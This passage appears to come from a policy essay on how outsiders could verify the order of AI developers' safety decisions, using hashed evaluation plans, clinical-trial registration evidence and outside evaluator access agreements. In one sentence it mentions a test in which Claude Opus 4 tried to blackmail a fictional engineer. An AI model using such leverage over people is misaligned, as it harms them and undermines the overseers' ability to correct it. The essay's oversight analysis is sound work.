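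| Dissent | Researchers raised the problems; whether anyone argued for launching is unknown | Weak |
| Unwelcome results | Worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations | Moderate |
| Pass mark set first | OpenAI refers to a "bar"; its level and date are unknown | Unknown |
| Standard enforced later | GPT-6.2 came out despite a decline in one kind of reporting | Mixed |
| Public explanation (straw in the wind) | The head of safety systems blamed the test results | Weak |
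| Internal message (smoking gun) | None public | Unknown |
| Plan tied to a score in advance (doubly decisive) | None public | Unknown |
| Refusal rate | One known cancellation; number of reviews, and of plans dropped before review, unknown | Unknown |
| Written report that carried the findings | None identified | Unknown |

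## What records would let others check the order of events?

Outsiders could check most of the order of events if developers left dated copies of a few documents with somebody else. Take the hypothetical developer whose executives read the internal safety report before they fix a launch for 26 March 2027. It could make that order verifiable in six steps:

1. On 4 January, a week before training starts, staff write the evaluation plan. It names the tests, the version of the model to test, the scoring method, the pass marks and what the company will do if the model fails.
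2. The same day, the developer deposits the plan with a third party, either as sealed text or as a cryptographic hash, and announces that this is the plan for the model.
3. Staff log every later change to the plan with its date, the reason, and whether they had already seen any results.
4. The developer deposits the test results on 12 March and the internal report on 17 March.
5. On 19 March the executives sign and deposit a decision memo. It gives the options they rejected and lists any contracts, invitations or announcements that already depended on a launch date.
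6. After the release, the developer publishes the plan and the log of changes. If they contain dangerous details, it opens them to an auditor instead.

### What a hash proves

A cryptographic hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Under SHA-256, a widely used standard, the code has 64 characters whatever the file's length. The same file always gives the same code, and changing a comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to write a second document that matches an existing code. The developer can therefore hand over the code on 4 January and keep the plan secret. When it publishes the plan after the launch, anyone can recalculate the code, and a match proves that the text existed by that date.

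The developer should add a long random number to the file first. Otherwise a rival who guessed the wording of a short plan could try every pass mark from 1% to 100% and see which one gave the right code.

A matching hash doesn't prove that the developer deposited only one plan. Suppose the developer secretly deposits three plans, which require extra safeguards if the model scores above 20%, 30% or 40% on a test of dangerous skills. The model scores 34%, and the developer reveals only the third plan, which requires no extra safeguards at that score. The hash is genuine, but the developer still chose the limit after seeing the score. The announcement in step 2 prevents this. A public register of deposits would also work if developers had to open every plan they had deposited for a model.

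A hash also shows only that a document existed by a certain date, so the memo of 19 March might date from February. The developer can rule that out by including the internal report's hash in the memo, because nobody could have known that hash before the report was final. The executives may still have committed themselves earlier, so the memo should list contracts and invitations that an auditor can compare with the company's other records.

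A hash also doesn't show that anybody read the plan. An executive can sign a memo containing the right hashes without opening either document. And if the developer later claims to have lost an embarrassing plan, nobody can recover the text from the hash. Depositing a sealed copy solves that problem but carries some risk of a leak.

A developer could also train its model to do well on the tests in its own plan. An outside evaluator can make this harder by keeping the test questions secret from the developer. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which Google can't see the evaluator's test prompts.

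### Clinical trials before and after registration

Medical researchers already name a trial's main and secondary outcomes in advance on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register that grew out of a 1997 US law. Researchers who test a heart drug may measure deaths, strokes, blood pressure and much else. If they can choose the main outcome after seeing the results, they can pick one that improved.

In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) compared results from before and after trial registration became standard. They identified 55 large trials of drugs or dietary supplements for heart disease that the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute had funded between 1970 and 2012.

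| | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 30 | 25 |
| Registered before publication | 0 | 25 |
| Significant benefit on the main outcome | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
| Significant harm | 1 | 1 |
| No significant effect | 12 | 22 |

Twelve of the 25 registered trials found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular outcome other than their main one. If the researchers could have picked their main outcome after seeing the results, between 48% and 56% of the 25 trials might have reported a success, close to the rate before 2000.

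The difference is large, but registration may not have caused all of it. Every later trial registered in advance and no earlier one did, so anything else that changed around 2000 could be partly responsible. Kaplan and Irvin found no sign that later trials compared drugs with tougher alternatives, since about 60% used a placebo in both periods. Industry influence is also unlikely to explain the drop, because it normally leads to more favorable results, and 23 of the 25 later trials had some industry support. But ordinary heart care had improved, which left new treatments less room to help, and the institute had become more involved in running the trials. Either change could explain part of the drop, and Kaplan and Irvin declined to claim that registration caused it.

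The comparison hardly changes if we leave out all trials that measured things like blood pressure, weight or the narrowing of an artery, which are easier to change than the number of heart attacks. More than half of the earlier trials were of this kind, which may also have made it easier for them to find a benefit. Without such trials, seven of the remaining 14 early trials found a benefit, against one of the remaining 21 later ones.

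Registration doesn't guarantee that researchers will keep to their plans. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published during six weeks in late 2015 against the protocol or register entry from before each trial began. They counted a change as correct if the researchers had declared it. Fifty-eight of the trials (87%) had discrepancies. The researchers had correctly reported 76% of their planned main outcomes and 55% of their secondary ones. They had also added 365 outcomes without saying so, more than five per trial. All five journals had endorsed reporting rules that forbid undeclared changes.

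A single missing secondary outcome was enough for a trial to count towards the 87%, so that figure isn't the share of trials with a doubtful main result. An earlier review of 27 studies found that a median of 31% of trials had a discrepancy in a main outcome. Goldacre and colleagues didn't judge motives, and some of the changes were probably innocent. Several editors misunderstood the rules, and the *New England Journal of Medicine* said it used its own judgement about which outcomes to report.

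The team wrote to the journals about all 58 trials. The journals published 23 of the letters, after a median delay of 99 days, and two journals published none. Registration made it possible to catch the changes, but somebody still had to compare the documents and find a place to publish the result. Obsolete did similar work in 2025 when it noticed that Anthropic had dropped its promise about ASL-4.

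Checking each trial took the team between one and seven hours. AI reports are longer, but checking them would still be manageable. If the twelve companies with safety frameworks each released four major models a year, and each check took 40 hours, the checks would take 1,920 hours a year, or about one full-time job.

### Employee-like access

The person doing that job would need access to the company's records and the freedom to publish. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", partly so they could verify that the company keeps its safety commitments. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

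Anthropic gave six METR staff employee-level access in October. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic is setting up three tiers of evaluators, with METR alone in the top one. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce will examine OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire studies the inner workings of models. thezvi quotes many of the agreements' terms.

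| Company and evaluator | What the evaluator can study | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: METR | Roughly what Anthropic's risk staff see, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | No veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public |
| Anthropic: SecureBio | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Anthropic must approve |
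| OpenAI: Apollo Research | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records, for four months | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| OpenAI: METR | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one RL run | Not described |
| OpenAI: Transluce | Alignment tests, their results and safety case documents, for six weeks | No public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
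| OpenAI: Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Some findings public; the main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

OpenAI's terms don't clearly give anyone the records of its release decisions. Transluce could use dated safety cases to check whether staff wrote them before a training run, but its task is to judge the quality and coverage of tests. OpenAI and Transluce plan about eight weeks of follow-up work in early 2027, which would include information on how test results inform releases. thezvi points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which was a main purpose of the September promise.

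METR is better placed to check the order of events at Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes the company as saying that staff can share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk. METR could therefore learn when people received a finding and what they did next. However, there is an exception for legally privileged material, which could hide important evidence because executives often consult lawyers about a launch.

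Apollo's rules for interviews could make it hard to publish a finding about timing. Suppose an OpenAI employee tells Apollo that executives fixed a launch date before testing began. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, which protects OpenAI from rumours. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, so readers would at least know that something was missing.

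These terms are still better than earlier ones. In June, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. Over the next two months, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's monitoring from the inside. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary. The researchers could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

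But OpenAI's November agreements don't meet the September promise. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who objects that no evaluator can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. For Apollo, OpenAI approves those employees in advance. OpenAI answers that embedded assessments have no agreed standards yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff. These are reasonable points about a pilot, but an employee would have Slack on the first day. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual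 property. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.)

Anthropic comes much closer to keeping its promise, though with only one evaluator, which it chose itself. Excluding model architecture makes the access less like an employee's, but this matters little for checking the order of events.

Even a short decision log would give outsiders more information than they have now. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) found that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee had formally asked for two models to be delayed, and that its requests for more information had delayed others. This came out in court testimony, without details of when or why the committee acted. Two dated log entries giving the committee's reasons would have supplied those details.

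### Outside reviews of risk reports

METR also reviews Anthropic's risk reports, and now keeps a record of its own work. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts with and without redactions. In May, METR (2026) published two reviews of the section on automated AI research in Anthropic's February report. One covered the text as METR had received it, and the other anticipated Anthropic's changes. Having both lets readers distinguish Anthropic's original text from its later changes.

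Evidence can stay private even after a review. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"* notes that the section relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey, and that the report only summarised their results. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work, but did not review whether Anthropic was right to exclude it.

Reviews also take a long time. Anthropic published its second risk report on 14 August 2026. METR published its review of the misalignment section 67 days later, on 20 October, and its review of the automated research section 83 days later, on 5 November. Anthropic has to publish a report every three to six months, so a review that takes 83 days may appear only about a week before the next report.

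Reviewers may also miss problems the company hasn't noticed. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had overlooked, and revised an earlier assessment of chemical and biological risk. A reviewer who had only compared the earlier assessment with Anthropic's records would probably have found that they agreed.

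### What candid records cost

Developers worry that evaluators will take their secrets to rivals. They have some reason to worry, since METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for public models and later probed its systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that the six METR employees work separately even from METR colleagues who have other projects with Anthropic. A hash avoids most of this risk because the text stays inside the company until after the launch.

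Depositing a hash takes minutes, but an outside review can take months. If a developer that releases a major model every 90 days waited 83 days for each review, its release cycle would almost double. The developer could instead deposit its documents before the launch and let an auditor compare them afterwards. The audit would come too late to stop a bad launch, but it could expose the problem before the next one. Writing the plan also takes time from staff who may have only a week or two for testing, which is another reason to write it before training.

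A more serious drawback is that people write cautiously when they expect strangers to read their work. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 described a test in which the model tried to blackmail a fictional engineer, and people online attacked the company over some of the results. Today Headline's *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know* argued that such reactions could make other developers less open. A developer that fears similar attacks could deposit a plan so vague that nothing it did would violate it. A register can discourage vague plans by refusing any that lack a specific test, a number and a consequence, much as trial registers require specific outcomes.

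Candid documents can also end up in court. When California's attorney general sued OpenAI, for example, he cited incidents that the company itself had reported to him. The legal risk may still be worth taking. In the earlier example, an accurate report before a training run was worth $100 million to the company. If candid wording added a 5% chance of losing a $400 million lawsuit, it would cost $20 million on average. But even if the company benefits overall, the employee who wrote the damaging sentence may get the blame. Lawyers may respond to the legal risk by joining every risk discussion so that the company can claim legal privilege, which at Anthropic would prevent METR from seeing the discussion.

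Lawmakers could stop plaintiffs from using a deposited risk estimate as evidence of fault, but this would also protect a company that ignored its own warning. A narrower solution is to publish each document's date and keep its text sealed unless a court or auditor has a reason to open it. Outsiders could then see, for example, that executives signed a launch contract three weeks before the safety report was final, without reading either document.
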